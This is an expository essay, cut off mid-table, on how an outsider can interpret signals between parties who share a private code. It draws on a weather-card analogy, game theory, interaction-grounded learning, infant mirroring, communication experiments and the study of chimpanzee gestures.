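A slightly larger game shows why. Rain, snow, wind and sun are equally likely, and call for a raincoat, boots, a scarf and sunglasses, respectively. Suske has a green, a red, a white and a blue card, and uses each for exactly one kind of weather, so there are 4!, or 24, possible codes. The stranger knows all this but never finds out what the weather is. At first he considers all the codes equally likely, so his uncertainty about the code is log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits.

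*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Each card comes up one day in four, so it takes 2 bits to specify which card Suske shows today. Because Wiske's copy specifies the card completely, the mutual information between signal and response is 2 bits, the most that four equally common cards allow.

Her copies do not help the stranger work out the code, though. Under every code Suske might use, each card has a probability of ¼ on any given day, and Wiske is certain to repeat it. A record of *n* days therefore has probability (¼)ⁿ under all 24 codes. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally probable under every hypothesis does not change their relative probabilities, so the 24 codes are still equally likely after a thousand days.

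Now suppose that Wiske chooses her outfit by the cards, and the stranger knows which outfit suits which weather and trusts her to know the code. The mutual information between card and outfit is again 2 bits. But when she takes a raincoat after seeing a green card, he can rule out every code in which green does not mean rain.

| Different cards seen so far | Codes left if Wiske copies | Codes left if she dresses by the card |
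|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 24 |
| 1 | 24 | 6 |
| 2 | 24 | 2 |
| 3 | 24 | 1 |

He gets the fourth card by elimination. On average he waits 1 + 4/3 + 4/2 days, or a little over four, to see three different cards.

Wiske sees only the card in both cases. She has to know what the card means to dress by it, but not to copy it. If Suske had used a different code, Wiske would have responded to the same card with different clothes but the same copy. A measure of how strongly responses depend on signals doesn't detect this difference, because it is 2 bits in both cases. The interpreter has to ask whether the responder would have behaved differently given the same signal if the code had been different.

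If Wiske copies on most days and dresses by the card on one day in ten, the stranger can still find the code, but only from the days when Wiske dresses by the card. The stranger's average wait rises to about 43 days.

His task would be easier if some kinds of weather were more common than others. Suppose 40 percent of days are rainy, 30 percent sunny, 20 percent windy and 10 percent snowy, and in a hundred days Suske shows 40 green cards, 30 red, 20 white and 10 blue. The obvious guess is that the most common card means the most common weather, the second most common card means the second most common weather, and so on. This record is (4/3)¹⁰, or about 18, times as probable under that code as under one that swaps rain and sun, and 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable as under one that swaps wind and snow. Codebreakers attack simple ciphers in the same way, by counting letters.

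All of this help comes from Suske's cards and the stranger's knowledge of the climate. Wiske's copies only repeat the colours on those cards, so the stranger could discard the copies without losing any information.

### When the reply is another signal

Wiske might instead answer green with white, white with red and red with blue. This leaves the stranger no better off, because her reply is a signal in the code he cannot read. He has to know what white means before he can use it to interpret the green card. He could look at how Suske reacts to white, but if Suske shows blue, the stranger has to interpret blue, and so on without end.

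A longer transcript doesn't help. If an account of what the cards mean fits the exchange, swapping rain and snow throughout gives another that fits equally well, as long as the two are equally common and the players only show cards. If white nearly always comes the day after blue, a stranger who knew that snow in this town tends to follow wind could match that pattern to the weather. But, as with the frequencies, he would be relying on Suske's cards and his own knowledge of the climate.

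The regress ends when somebody does something the stranger can understand without knowing the code, such as closing a window or putting on boots. Two language models that only echo each other's messages never reach that point.

An interpreter can still learn from an echo if he produces it himself. Quine's linguist repeated a speaker's words back to him to find out which word meant "yes". The repetition contained nothing new, so the linguist learned from the speaker's reaction to it.

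### Tit-for-tat

Players can also copy each other's moves as a strategy. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player of *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then always repeats the other player's last move. This rule became famous around 1980, when it won computer tournaments organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

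Suppose an observer has watched two players cooperate for a hundred rounds. The responder may be playing tit-for-tat, cooperating unconditionally, or playing *grim trigger*, which means cooperating until the other player defects once and then defecting forever. All three rules produce the same hundred rounds, but the responder's moves after a single defection by the other player would differ between them.

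| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other player | cooperate | cooperate | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Tit-for-tat | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | defect | cooperate |
| Unconditional cooperation | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Grim trigger | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect |

Round 4 rules out unconditional cooperation, and round 5 separates tit-for-tat from grim trigger. The defection reveals a response that was missing from the record, as the blue card would have if Suske had dared to show it.

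But the observer has learned only the responder's rule. Tit-for-tat responds in the same way whether the other player defected out of greed, by accident or to see what would happen. If both players use tit-for-tat, one accidental defection in round 3 makes them take turns defecting from then on. A player who defects in round 50 is then only copying their opponent's defection in round 49, not showing present hostility.

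The observer has a further problem if he sees the players press a left or a right button but doesn't know the payoffs or which button means cooperate. "Repeat the other player's last move" is the same rule whichever button that is, so only the opening move can help. If he knows that the responder opens by cooperating, and it opens with left, then left means cooperate. But a suspicious version of tit-for-tat, which opens by defecting, would produce the same record if left meant defect. To tell the two versions apart, he needs to know the payoffs, as the stranger did with the raincoats.

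### The reflection problem

In these examples the observer knows that one player is copying the other, but often an observer can't be sure of that. In *Identification problems in the social sciences and everyday life*, the economist Manski asks the reader to imagine seeing a person and a mirror image move at almost the same time. The image may be causing the person to move, the person may be causing the image to move, or some outside stimulus may be moving both. Manski points out that observation alone cannot settle this, however many people and mirrors one watches. We know the answer only because we already know something about how mirrors work.

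The stranger is in a similar position if Suske and Wiske come to their windows each morning and hold up the same colour at about the same time. Wiske may be copying Suske, Suske may be copying Wiske, or they may both have heard the forecast. If Wiske is copying, her card is no check on his. If they both heard the forecast, her card is a second report on the weather, and at least one of them has made a mistake on any day when the cards differ. In that case the stranger would also know that the cards depend on something beyond the two players, much as Davidson's triangle requires.

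*Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1991) gives the problem a mathematical form. The paper asks whether people behave in some way because others in their group do, as when teenagers drop out of a school where many others have. In a simple version, a person's expected behaviour is

*b* × (group's average behaviour) + *c* × (person's own trait),

where *b* is the influence of the group. Averaging over the group gives an equation for the average behaviour *m* in terms of the average trait *t*: *m* = *bm* + *ct*, so *m* = *ct*/(1 − *b*). If everyone in a group has the same trait, each person's expected behaviour is also *ct*/(1 − *b*). The data then reveal only the ratio *c*/(1 − *b*). A ratio of 2 fits people who ignore one another (*b* = 0, *c* = 2), and it fits people who are strongly influenced by their group (*b* = ½, *c* = 1) equally well.

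Manski finds that a group's influence also can't be estimated at the opposite extreme, where every group has the same mix of traits, because all groups then have the same average behaviour. A researcher can estimate the influence only when traits and groups are "moderately" related, and has to know beforehand whom people compare themselves with. For example, a researcher might know students' ability, ethnicity and school results. Students may match the average of others with the same ability and ethnicity, with ability having no direct effect, or the group may have no effect at all. The results are consistent with both explanations.

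Manski mentions two sources of evidence besides records of behaviour: controlled experiments and people's own statements about why they act as they do. The stranger can't understand Wiske's statements, but he can experiment by holding up a randomly chosen card where only she can see it. If she matches his card whatever the forecast, she is copying, and her replies are useless for learning the code.

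### An echo with a verdict

Feedback that contains a copy of the learner's signal can still be useful if it also contains other information. The original method for Interaction-Grounded Learning, from 2021, assumed that feedback depended only on whether the learner's act was right, which is often unrealistic. For example, if a system displays its guess on a screen and records the user's brain activity, the recording reflects the sight of the guess as well as the user's opinion of it.

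*Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) first shows that an agent cannot learn which acts are right from feedback that only repeats the context and the act. If these two determine whether the act was right, someone who already knew the rule could work out the verdict from the feedback. But the feedback gives the learner no new information, because the learner already knew the context and the act. For any environment in which a learning method succeeds, one can construct another that produces the same observations but has different right answers, and the method must fail there.

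Their solution weakens the 2021 assumption by letting the feedback depend on the act as well as the verdict. Once those two are given, the feedback still must not depend on the context.

Suppose that each morning the stranger looks at the sky and hands Wiske one of ten garments. She repeats the garment's name in her own language, in a high or low voice depending on whether the garment suits the weather. He doesn't know that the name is the echo and the pitch is the verdict. He sorts his records by garment. The word is the same on every raincoat morning, so it can't explain any difference between those mornings, but the pitch varies with the look of the sky. By the new assumption, the sky can affect her reply to a raincoat only by making the raincoat right or wrong, so the part of her reply that the sky predicts must be the verdict.

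The algorithm does this for each act separately. It looks for a function *f* that estimates the verdict from the context and a function *ψ* that estimates it from the feedback. The two should agree on real rounds but disagree when the algorithm pairs contexts with feedback from other rounds. This amounts to making their covariance as large as possible, and the covariance works out at

*q*(1 − *q*) · (*f*₁ − *f*₀) · (*ψ*₁ − *ψ*₀).

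Here *q* is the share of rounds in which the act was right, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mark each function's average when the act was right and when it was wrong. If Wiske only repeated the name in a flat voice, *ψ*₁ and *ψ*₀ would be equal for every decoder, so the expression would be zero whatever the stranger did and he would have nothing to maximise.

The expression stays the same if both differences change sign, so the learner still can't tell approval from disapproval. As with the 2021 method, the learner must know something about how often random acts succeed. But it must now know this for each act, because Wiske might approve of a raincoat in a high voice and of boots in a low one. Knowing that each garment is right on fewer than half of the mornings is enough.

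Xie and colleagues also give an example on which the 2021 method fails. A learner sees a number from 1 to 10 and has to choose the same number. If it is wrong, the feedback is the number it chose, and if it is right, the feedback is the next number up, with 1 following 10. A perfect learner receives all ten numbers equally often, and so does a learner that chooses at random. The 2021 method relies on some feedback becoming more common than it is under random choice, so perfect play scores zero. A learner that always chooses 1 receives a 1 nine times in ten, compared with one time in ten under random choice. If the learner takes 1 to mean approval, its useless policy scores 0.8.

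They then compared the methods on 271 classification datasets in which no single answer was right for more than half of the examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new examples.

| | All 271 datasets | 83 datasets with at least 70,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Learner that is told whether each answer was right | 58.0 | 58.4 |
| 2022 method | 35.7 | 50.1 |
| Same answer every time | 25.3 | 22.6 |
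| 2021 method | 15.7 | 11.9 |

The 2022 method needs a lot of data, but with enough it comes fairly close to a learner that knows the verdicts. These tests used tidy feedback, a pair of numbers giving the act and the verdict.

A second test was a computer simulation based on recordings from real brains. In it, a person imagined a 7, an 8 or a 9, and the system displayed its guess. The feedback blended the brain's response to the displayed number with its judgement of whether the guess matched. The 2022 method guessed 89 percent of the numbers correctly with 1 percent noise and 64 percent with 10 percent noise. The 2021 method stayed at about a third, which is chance.

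Zhang and colleagues' method allows for dependence on the context instead of the act. Allowing any dependence on both would again admit responders that only copy the signal.

### Parents who imitate their babies

A response that copies the signal is useless to these learners because they already know what they did. A baby may learn something when someone copies its angry face, however, because it has never seen its own face. *Imitation recognition and its prosocial effects in 6-month old infants* describes a common proposal that being imitated lets babies connect how an action feels with how it looks.

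In *The social biofeedback theory of parental affect-mirroring*, Gergely and Watson (1996) argue that babies cannot at first tell their own emotions apart, and that they learn to do so from parents who reflect those emotions back to them. They compare this to biofeedback training, in which a person learns to notice a bodily change, such as a change in blood pressure, because an external signal appears whenever it happens.

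*A szülői érzelmi tükrözés szociális biofeedback modellje* (Gergely and Watson, 1998), the Hungarian version of the paper, explains how a baby could keep track of two probabilities to find out what a parent's expression follows.

- *Sufficiency* is the probability that the event follows when the baby does something.
- *Necessity* is the probability that the baby had done that thing when the event occurs.

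A mobile might be tied by a string to the baby's right leg. The baby kicks with each leg equally often and at first treats all kicks alike. Only half of the kicks move the mobile, so sufficiency is 0.5, but a kick precedes every movement, so necessity is 1. When necessity is higher, the baby should consider a narrower class of actions. If it considers only right-leg kicks, sufficiency rises to 1 and necessity stays at 1. When sufficiency is higher, the baby should consider a wider class.

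Gergely and Watson suggest that babies learn to recognise their own emotions from a parent's mirrored expressions. When the parent makes an angry face, the baby looks for the combination of feelings and movements that came before it. Since the parent mirrors anger when the baby seems angry, that combination corresponds to anger, and the baby learns from the parent to treat it as one category.

If a mother copied her baby's angry expression too realistically, the baby might conclude that she was angry, which would frighten it further. Gergely and Watson think parents avoid this by *marking* the expression, usually by exaggerating it, as people do in make-believe. In their account, the marking keeps the baby from attributing the emotion to the parent, and the baby attributes it to itself because the parent's expression is closely linked to its own behaviour. They consider the word "mirroring"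 misleading because a real mirror reproduces every movement perfectly, and children do not recognise themselves in one until they are about two.

Emotional contagion is an example of copying without these features. When one baby in a room cries, another often starts too. *Self-regulation and Beyond* (Taipale, 2016) argues that the second baby has become sad itself, rather than sympathising with the first or mistaking the first baby's sadness for its own. The second baby copies the cry without classifying it, so the first baby has no classification to learn.

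The evidence from real families is mixed. *The functional architecture of mother-infant communication* followed mothers and babies for nine weeks and found no support for the idea that frequent responses make babies' social expressions increase. Mothers responded to only a minority of what their babies did. *The Effects of Maternal Mirroring on the Development of Infant Social Expressiveness* compared babies with and without a cleft lip over their first two months. Social expressions increased more slowly in the babies with a cleft, and the study traced this to their mothers mirroring them less, partly because the mothers looked less at their babies' mouths. Mothers in this study also mirrored only a small proportion of their babies' expressions, but they were highly selective about which ones.

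That last finding fits Gergely and Watson's account, because mirroring that is rare but selective has low sufficiency and high necessity, the pattern they expect of an attentive parent. The cleft-lip study is good evidence that mirroring matters, but it does not show that babies learn from mirroring which emotion they are having, since more frequent smiling could have other causes.

*Early maternal mirroring predicts infant motor system activation during facial expression observation* offers more direct evidence on the proposed link between seeing and doing. Babies whose mothers had mirrored them more in the first weeks later showed more activity in the brain's motor system when watching facial expressions. However, they also showed this activity when watching sad faces, although their mothers had rarely mirrored negative expressions, so mirroring is unlikely to be the only source of the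 link.

### Learning what a sound counts as

Children may learn to pronounce words in a similar way, with the caregiver comparing the child's sounds with those of adults. In the usual account, the child makes this comparison and adjusts its own sounds. But a small vocal tract cannot produce the same sounds as a large one, so the child would already have to know which differences to ignore. Howard and Messum (2014), in *Learning to Pronounce First Words in Three Languages*, tested the caregiver explanation with Elija, a computer model of an infant.

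1. Elija moves a simulated vocal tract at random, and keeps movements that produce distinctive sounds or sensations. This gave it 927 utterances.
2. It plays each one to a human caregiver and listens for three seconds. If the caregiver answers, Elija stores the answer together with the movement. If not, it discards the movement.
3. The caregiver says a word with pauses between the syllables. Elija matches each syllable to the most similar answer it has stored and makes the movements that go with those answers.

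At no point does Elija compare its own voice with the caregiver's. It compares only the caregiver's speech with the caregiver's earlier speech.

Eight speakers of English, French and German played the caregiver in the main experiment and were free to respond or not. Howard and Messum report response rates for six of them, who answered between 53 and 91 percent of the utterances. Every utterance got an answer from at least one of the six. If we exclude one man who mimicked far more than the others, over 94 percent of answers were *reformulations*, in which the caregiver turned Elija's noise into well-formed sounds of their own language. The rest were mimicry or replies such as "Good morning!", as if Elija had said something.

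The caregivers' languages affected what they heard. English speakers often answered with a *w* where German speakers, whose language has no such sound, answered with an *f* or a *v*. So Elija learned to treat the same noise as a different speech sound depending on the caregiver's language. The caregivers then taught it some simple words in all three languages.

This shows that the mechanism can work with ordinary human responses, though not that children use it. Howard and Messum think it could also help explain the old puzzle of why some children say "fis" for "fish" long after they can hear the difference in other people's speech. This is odd if children learn by comparing sounds. But if adults have been answering the child's "fis" with "fish", the child would have reason to think that its version counts as right.

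Robots have learned facial expressions by similar means. *Imitation as a Communication Tool for Online Facial Expression Learning and Recognition* starts from a mathematical model in which a baby that learns by linking what it sees to its own movements succeeds only if its parents imitate it. In *Teaching a Robot to Read Faces*, D'Urso, Boucenna and colleagues (2025) had 18 people sit in front of a robot head and copy its five expressions: happiness, sadness, surprise, anger and a neutral face. The robot can't see its own face, but it has access to which expression it is making. It learned to predict its own expression from the face in front of it, adjusting its connections in proportion to the error.

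The robot then had to recognise people's expressions. It got between 65 and 85 percent right, depending on the expression, when it could use the whole face. When the researchers restricted its attention to the mouth after training, the average fell to about 35 percent, not far above the 20 percent expected from guessing.

The robot learns which human face goes with each of its own states, and relies on people to copy its expressions accurately. If all 18 participants had frowned when it smiled and smiled when it frowned, it would have learned the reverse by the same rule. Its state called "anger" is only a motor setting, so the training doesn't teach it what angry people are likely to do.

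### Copies that pass through categories

Elija's caregivers helped because they did not copy exactly. Suppose an infant makes twelve different sounds equally often. A perfect mimic returns all twelve, so the mutual information between sound and answer is log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. The infant hears its own sounds in a deeper voice and learns nothing about which differences matter. A caregiver who answers with four syllables, using each for three of the sounds, reduces the mutual information to 2 bits. But the infant can now find out which sounds count as the same, because the caregiver's answers depend on a language that the infant doesn't yet know.

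The stranger can use this to test whether Wiske is only copying what she sees, by showing her a lime card and an olive one. If she answers lime with lime and olive with olive, she is copying. If she answers both with her ordinary green card, she is sorting the cards into kinds, and he has learned that the two shades count as one signal.

An outside interpreter who speaks the caregiver's language can learn more than this, because she turns an unfamiliar noise into a syllable or word he knows. But he learns only what she took the noise to be. The English speakers answered one of Elija's utterances with *w* and the German speakers answered the same utterance with *v*, though it stood for neither sound. The stranger on the street has no familiar language to help him. He knows that lime and olive are both green to Wiske, but all 24 codes are still as likely as before.

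## Experiments with people who have no shared code

Elija's caregivers could sort its noises because they already had a language. Experimenters can also study communication where neither side can use an existing language. Two adults sit at separate computers, unable to speak or write to each other, and are given a reason to coordinate. Some of these experiments track how a signal acquires a meaning over successive rounds. Others compare the participants with people who only watched or listened.

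### Lewis's game in the laboratory

In *Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Meaning of Messages in Sender-Receiver Games* (Blume et al., 1998), people played signalling games with messages that meant nothing beforehand. Economists call such messages *cheap talk* because sending one doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff (Crawford, 1998, *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*). The players could have stayed in a pooling equilibrium, with every responder ignoring the messages, but small groups fairly quickly developed conventions about what the messages meant.

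How quickly a responder can learn a code depends on what she finds out after each round. Suppose Wiske takes her raincoat and learns only whether the round succeeded. If there are two kinds of weather, rain and sun, she can always work out which it was, because success means rain and failure means sun. With four kinds of weather, a failure still leaves three possibilities. A stranger who knew the rules and was told the same results could learn the code from Wiske's rounds as fast as she does, since Wiske's only advantage is that she chooses what to try.

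Players' interests may also diverge. Suppose that Wiske wants a raincoat for rain and boots for snow, while Suske hopes to borrow the raincoat on any wet day. Both gain if the cards separate wet days from dry ones, but only Wiske gains if they also separate rain from snow. In *Evolution of communication with partial common interest*, Blume, DeJong and colleagues (2001) studied games in which interests overlap only partly, using both meaningless messages and messages with an established meaning. Players managed to communicate under all four of the incentive conditions tested, but not every time. A cautious prediction based on players' shared interests fitted all the results, while theories that try to identify the exact equilibrium did less well. Blume and colleagues also saw significant deterioration in communication and changes in what messages meant, so an interpreter who has learned a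 code from such players cannot count on it to last.

### Making a movement count as a signal

In these games the players know from the start which acts are signals, because the experimenter gives them a set of messages. Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie (2009) removed that help too in *Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication*. In their Embodied Communication Game, each of two players moves a stick figure around their own box of four squares. The computer colours each square red, blue, green or yellow at random. Both players see both figures move, but each sees only the colours in their own box. Once both have pressed the space bar to finish, the computer reveals all the colours, and the pair scores a point if the two figures are standing on the same colour. The boxes always share at least one colour, so the pair can always score.

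The players can communicate only by moving their figures, which they also have to do to reach a square. The figures move in a straight line from the centre of one square to the centre of another, so players can't trace letters. A player who wants to communicate must first find a movement that the other will recognise as a message before the two can agree on what it means.

The 24 players were split into 12 pairs and never met their partners. They played for 40 minutes after a short practice period. A pair's final score was its longest unbroken run of points, so lucky guesses could not add up to a high score. Seven pairs reported that they had managed to communicate, and they scored between 14 and 83. The other five scored between 3 and 7 and reported that they had failed, even though all the players were fluent in a language.

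Five of the seven successful pairs built their code in roughly the same way.

1. Both players go to the same colour, often red, whenever they have it.
2. One of them has no red. Instead of going straight to another square, this player runs back and forth along one side of the box or circles it, to convey something like "No red!"
3. The other player notices, and chooses a different colour even though red is available.
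4. After some misses, they settle on the same second colour, say blue.
5. The movement now means "blue", and the pair easily agrees on movements for the remaining two colours.

The first step involves no communication and brings a pair only limited success, because both boxes contain red in only about 48 percent of rounds if the computer picks each square's colour independently. But it gives each player an expectation about what the other will do, so the odd movement in step 2 stands out. Across two versions of the experiment, 17 of 24 pairs included a player who tried to draw attention to a movement by repeating it. The partner caught on in all six of these pairs that had a default colour, but in only three of the other eleven.

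Scott-Phillips and colleagues counted a partner as having recognised a movement as a signal only if the pair went on to build a code with it, so a partner who recognised the signal but never worked out its meaning would be counted as having missed it. The second version of the experiment gives stronger evidence. Twelve new pairs played a game in which they could never score on the same colour twice in a row, though they weren't told this. Any code from the first version would have worked just as well, but a default colour was no longer much use on its own. Only two of the twelve pairs succeeded.

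This history makes the record hard for an outsider to interpret. An outsider who joins late sees one figure circle its box and both figures finish on blue, and he can correctly conclude that circling means blue. If he combines every round from the beginning, he finds circling followed by several colours, because at first it meant only that the sender had no red.

The best pairs also answered each other. A player who lacked the colour the other had suggested would make the movement for a different one, and they would continue until they found a colour they shared. Among the nine successful pairs in the two versions, those that started doing this earlier scored higher, with a correlation of about 0.75. An outsider faces the same regress as with Wiske's answering cards, but here it ends when both figures stop and the computer reveals the colours.

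### One token, two opposite meanings

Even after a code has formed, an outsider may misread a signal by expecting it to mean the same thing each time. Misyak, Noguchi and Chater (2016), in *Instantaneous Conventions*, had people play a game with three boxes, each containing a banana or a scorpion. The sender sees what is inside and can place tokens on the boxes. The responder, who sees the scene from the opposite side, then opens boxes with axes, using one axe per box. Both want as many bananas as possible and no scorpions. Shadows on the ground show how many bananas there are but not where, and on some trials a wall hides the shadows from the responder.

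When there was one banana and one token, senders put the token on the banana at least 95 percent of the time. Suppose instead there are two bananas, one scorpion, one token and two axes, and both players can see the shadows. If the sender marks a banana, the responder can open that box but has to guess between the other two, so they get 1.5 bananas on average. If the sender marks the scorpion and the responder opens the other two boxes, they get both bananas. This reverses the meaning of the token, and the players have no way to announce the change.

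In the first experiment, 22 students played 64 rounds, each time with a new randomly chosen partner. In the second, 16 senders placed their tokens on one day and 16 responders interpreted them on another, and nobody learned how any choice turned out. The table shows how often senders marked the scorpion when there were two bananas.

| Tokens | Axes | Responder can see the shadows | Live partners | No live partner or feedback |
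|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | yes | 2% | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | yes | 91% | 56% |
| 1 | 2 | no | 48% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 32% | 38% |

Marking the scorpion was already the most common choice the first time players with live partners faced the second situation, so they had not learned it gradually from rewards. The second experiment supports this because its players received no feedback, although the reversal was less reliable, with responders opening both unmarked boxes 45 percent of the time.

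The last row is less surprising than it looks because, with only one axe, the pair can get at most one banana, and either convention secures it if both players follow it. The row with the wall is more informative because the sender sees the same bananas, scorpion and tokens as in the row above, but the responder no longer knows how many bananas there are. Many senders took this into account, but nearly half still marked the scorpion in the first experiment.

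An outsider who compiles a single table of signals and responses will do badly here. Suppose that rounds with one banana and rounds with two are equally common, that the players always have one token and two axes, and that they choose the best convention each time. The responder then opens the marked box in only half of the rounds, so the outsider would conclude from the table that the token means nothing. But if he knows that the players want bananas, he can still learn from each response. When the responder avoids the marked box, he can conclude that this token marked a scorpion. To predict the next response, he has to count the axes and tokens and work out what each player can see, including what each can tell the other sees.

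In an earlier abstract, *Invertible signals*, Misyak, Noguchi and Chater (2015) argued that such reversals are a problem both for theories that people learn signals by association and for theories that they reason about one another's thoughts. They proposed instead that people use *joint inference*, in which both players consider which convention would make most sense for the pair, given what they both know. The results are hard to explain by association, but they are less clear evidence against reasoning about another's mind, since a sender who changes her signal because of the wall has to keep track of what her partner can see.

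### Hearing every word

Psychologists have also compared participants with outsiders who speak the same language and so already know the code. In one common task, a *director* describes a set of tangrams, abstract figures made of geometric shapes, and an *addressee* who cannot see the director's set has to put her own in the same order. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs found in 1986 that the two people work on a description together until both accept it, then shorten it each time the figure comes up again. A long account of somebody skating with one leg out behind might eventually become "the skater".

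Schober and Clark (1989), in *Understanding by addressees and overhearers*, added a third person who listened to the exchange and tried to arrange the same figures. The overhearers did worse than the addressees, although they had heard the same words. Schober and Clark's explanation was that people in a conversation build their understanding together, while an overhearer only hears the result. An addressee can keep the director from moving on until she understands. But if she recognises the skater at once, the director moves on even if the overhearer hasn't found it yet.

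A similar gap appeared when Kraut, Lewis and Swezey (1982) had people describe the plot of a film to an addressee while someone else listened. Addressees followed the story better than overhearers did, and better still when they could respond freely. A flaw in the experiment is that the speakers did not know when the experimenters had cut off the addressee's replies, so they may have taken the silence for understanding and left things out.

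Outsiders do gain something from an addressee's responses, however. *Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion* describes an experiment by Fox Tree in which overhearers understood descriptions of abstract shapes better when they listened to two people talking than to one. A follow-up study traced the benefit to hearing more than one perspective on a shape. An addressee who says "you mean the one like a heron?" gives the overhearer a second description, while one who only copies the speaker by repeating "the skater" adds nothing new.

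Speakers seem to know that overhearing a conversation is not enough to learn the short descriptions used in it. In a 1992 experiment, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark had directors change partners partway through. Directors went back to longer descriptions if the new partner had only overheard the first conversation, but kept using the short ones if the new partner had been part of it without being the one addressed.

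All these outsiders could at least understand the words, whereas an outsider to an invented graphical code has no words to go on. Misyak and colleagues explain that in many experiments on such codes, people play something like the drawing game Pictionary, and their pictures start as likenesses and become simpler and more symbolic with use. An observer who arrives late would see the simplified symbols without the earlier drawings that explain them. Scott-Phillips and colleagues cite work by Garrod and others which found that interaction is crucial to how these sign systems develop.

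*Learning Signal-Meaning Mappings in an Emergent Communication System using Neural Networks* (Blom, 2022) describes a game by Galantucci in which two players try to meet in one of four rooms. They can communicate only by writing on a pad where the marks drift downwards and quickly fade. Some pairs numbered the rooms, while others drew the rooms' icons or used a kind of map. An observer who had learned one pair's signs might therefore completely misread another pair's.

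### A network that watched the game

Blom's own experiment uses neural networks as outsiders instead of people. The data are records of 23 pairs of people who played the Embodied Communication Game for 40 minutes. Blom trained a separate network for each player to predict, from that player's moves and positions in a round, the colour on which the player finished. The networks were not given the colours in the box or anything the partner did. Blom tested them on rounds not used in training.

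The networks were right 67 percent of the time on average for players who reported that they had communicated, and 30 percent for those who reported that they had not or were unsure. Random guessing among the four colours would give 25 percent. Accuracy also rose with the share of rounds that the pair had won, with a correlation of 0.90. We would expect these results if the networks were picking up a code where there was one. However, some of the accuracy may come from players who had a default colour. Such players often finish on that colour, so a network can do fairly well by always guessing it. Blom found that the less accurate networks tended to guess the most common colour.

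In one pair, the first player tried from the third round to signal green by circling the box, blue by moving from side to side along the bottom, red by moving up and down on the left, and yellow by moving up and down on the right. The partner took about half an hour to realise this. The network predicted the first player's colours correctly 95 percent of the time, but the partner's only 41 percent. The first player had a consistent code for most of the session, even while the partner did not understand it. An outsider would have learned very little from the partner's behaviour in those early rounds, but could have recovered the code from the first player's moves and final colours.

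So a watcher can sometimes do better than a participant. But the network had help with what the partner found hardest, because Blom had already decided that the movements were worth reading and might stand for colours. Blom left recognising a signal outside the project. The training also supplied the colour on which the sender finished, which in a successful round is what the signal was about, so the network was in much the same position as a stranger who hears the forecast.

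### Expectations that all the players share

Taking part helped people for different reasons in different experiments. The tangram addressees could stop a speaker and ask. Players in the Embodied Communication Game could try a movement, see whether the partner reacted and repeat it if not. Butterfill described a somewhat different advantage, in which a participant infers the other's goal from her own. Participants in these games don't need to make that inference because the experimenter tells everyone the goal.

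The experiments do not separate the effect of taking part from the effect of resembling one's partner. When a figure suddenly runs back and forth, the partner has to find this odd in the way the sender expected. Players also chose red as their first colour more often than chance, which Scott-Phillips and colleagues attribute to a general human bias towards red. In the banana game, both players have to find the same convention sensible without discussing it. The participants were alike even by human standards, since Misyak and colleagues tested undergraduates at a single university and Scott-Phillips and colleagues recruited through a student-employment website.

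Theoretical work suggests that this likeness matters a great deal. Blythe and Fisch (2025), in *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication*, present a model in which a communication system can develop if individuals behave predictably in a given situation and their psychological states are aligned before anyone produces a signal. Both conditions can hold without any communication, so the model does not assume an existing code. But an outside interpreter who does not share those psychological states starts without the second condition.

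Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014), in *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, go further and argue that probably only humans can show that they are trying to communicate. *The evolution of communication* contrasts the Embodied Communication Game with animal signalling and evolved robots. In animals and robots, communication tends to grow out of behaviour that was at first one-sided, such as a cue, or coercion, which affects others who have not adapted to respond to it. Pairs in the Embodied Communication Game established communication without starting from either.

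If that is right, success between two people is weak evidence that a person could interpret a very different sender, even by taking part in the exchange. None of these experiments paired a person with a partner who found different things surprising or sensible. Blom's networks had no human expectations to draw on, so they had to learn from the finishing colours and needed new training for each player.

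## Field studies of ape gestures

Primatologists who study wild apes have to interpret another species' signals without being able to question the sender or take part in the exchange. They have still compiled something close to a dictionary of ape gestures, largely by watching how other apes respond.

The meanings of some gestures are easy to guess. A chimpanzee scratches itself loudly and another comes over to groom it, or it holds out a hand and another gives it food. But a responder may also misunderstand, refuse or hit back. *Great ape gestures* (Byrne, Cartmill and colleagues, 2017) therefore argues that a gesture's effects are not enough to show what the sender wanted, and also looks at what the sender does next. A sender that stops gesturing probably got the response it wanted, while one that continues probably did not.

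### The apparently satisfactory outcome

Hobaiter and Byrne (2014), in *The Meanings of Chimpanzee Gestures*, applied this idea to wild chimpanzees in Uganda's Budongo Forest.

1. They filmed the chimpanzees and picked out gestures, which they defined as movements of the body, limbs or head that achieve nothing by physical force.
2. They kept only gestures that the sender seemed to aim at another ape. Typical signs are that it checks whether the other is looking, waits for a response, or carries on when none comes.
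3. They noted how the responder reacted and whether the sender then stopped.
4. If the sender stopped, and could plausibly have wanted the reaction, they counted the reaction as an *apparently satisfactory outcome*.

A gesture's meaning is the outcome, or the small set of outcomes, that recurs over many uses.

Hobaiter and Byrne recorded 4,531 gestures in 3,419 bouts of communication, 3,175 of which ended with the sender apparently satisfied. They sorted the outcomes into 19 kinds. Seventeen start or develop something, such as grooming or travelling together, and the other two are "stop that" and "move away".

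At first the gestures looked very ambiguous. Only 10 of the 66 types had a single outcome, and Hobaiter and Byrne had seen seven of those ten no more than three times each. Much of the ambiguity came from play, in which apes may not use gestures with their usual meanings. After excluding play, Hobaiter and Byrne had enough data to assign meanings to 36 gesture types, covering 15 outcomes. For 35 of the 36, the mix of outcomes differed significantly from the mix for gestures in general.

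Hobaiter and Byrne called a gesture's meaning "tight" if at least 70 percent of its uses had the same outcome, and "loose" if 50 to 70 percent did. Thirteen gestures had tight meanings, eleven had loose ones, and the other twelve were ambiguous.

| Gesture | Most common outcome | Second most common outcome |
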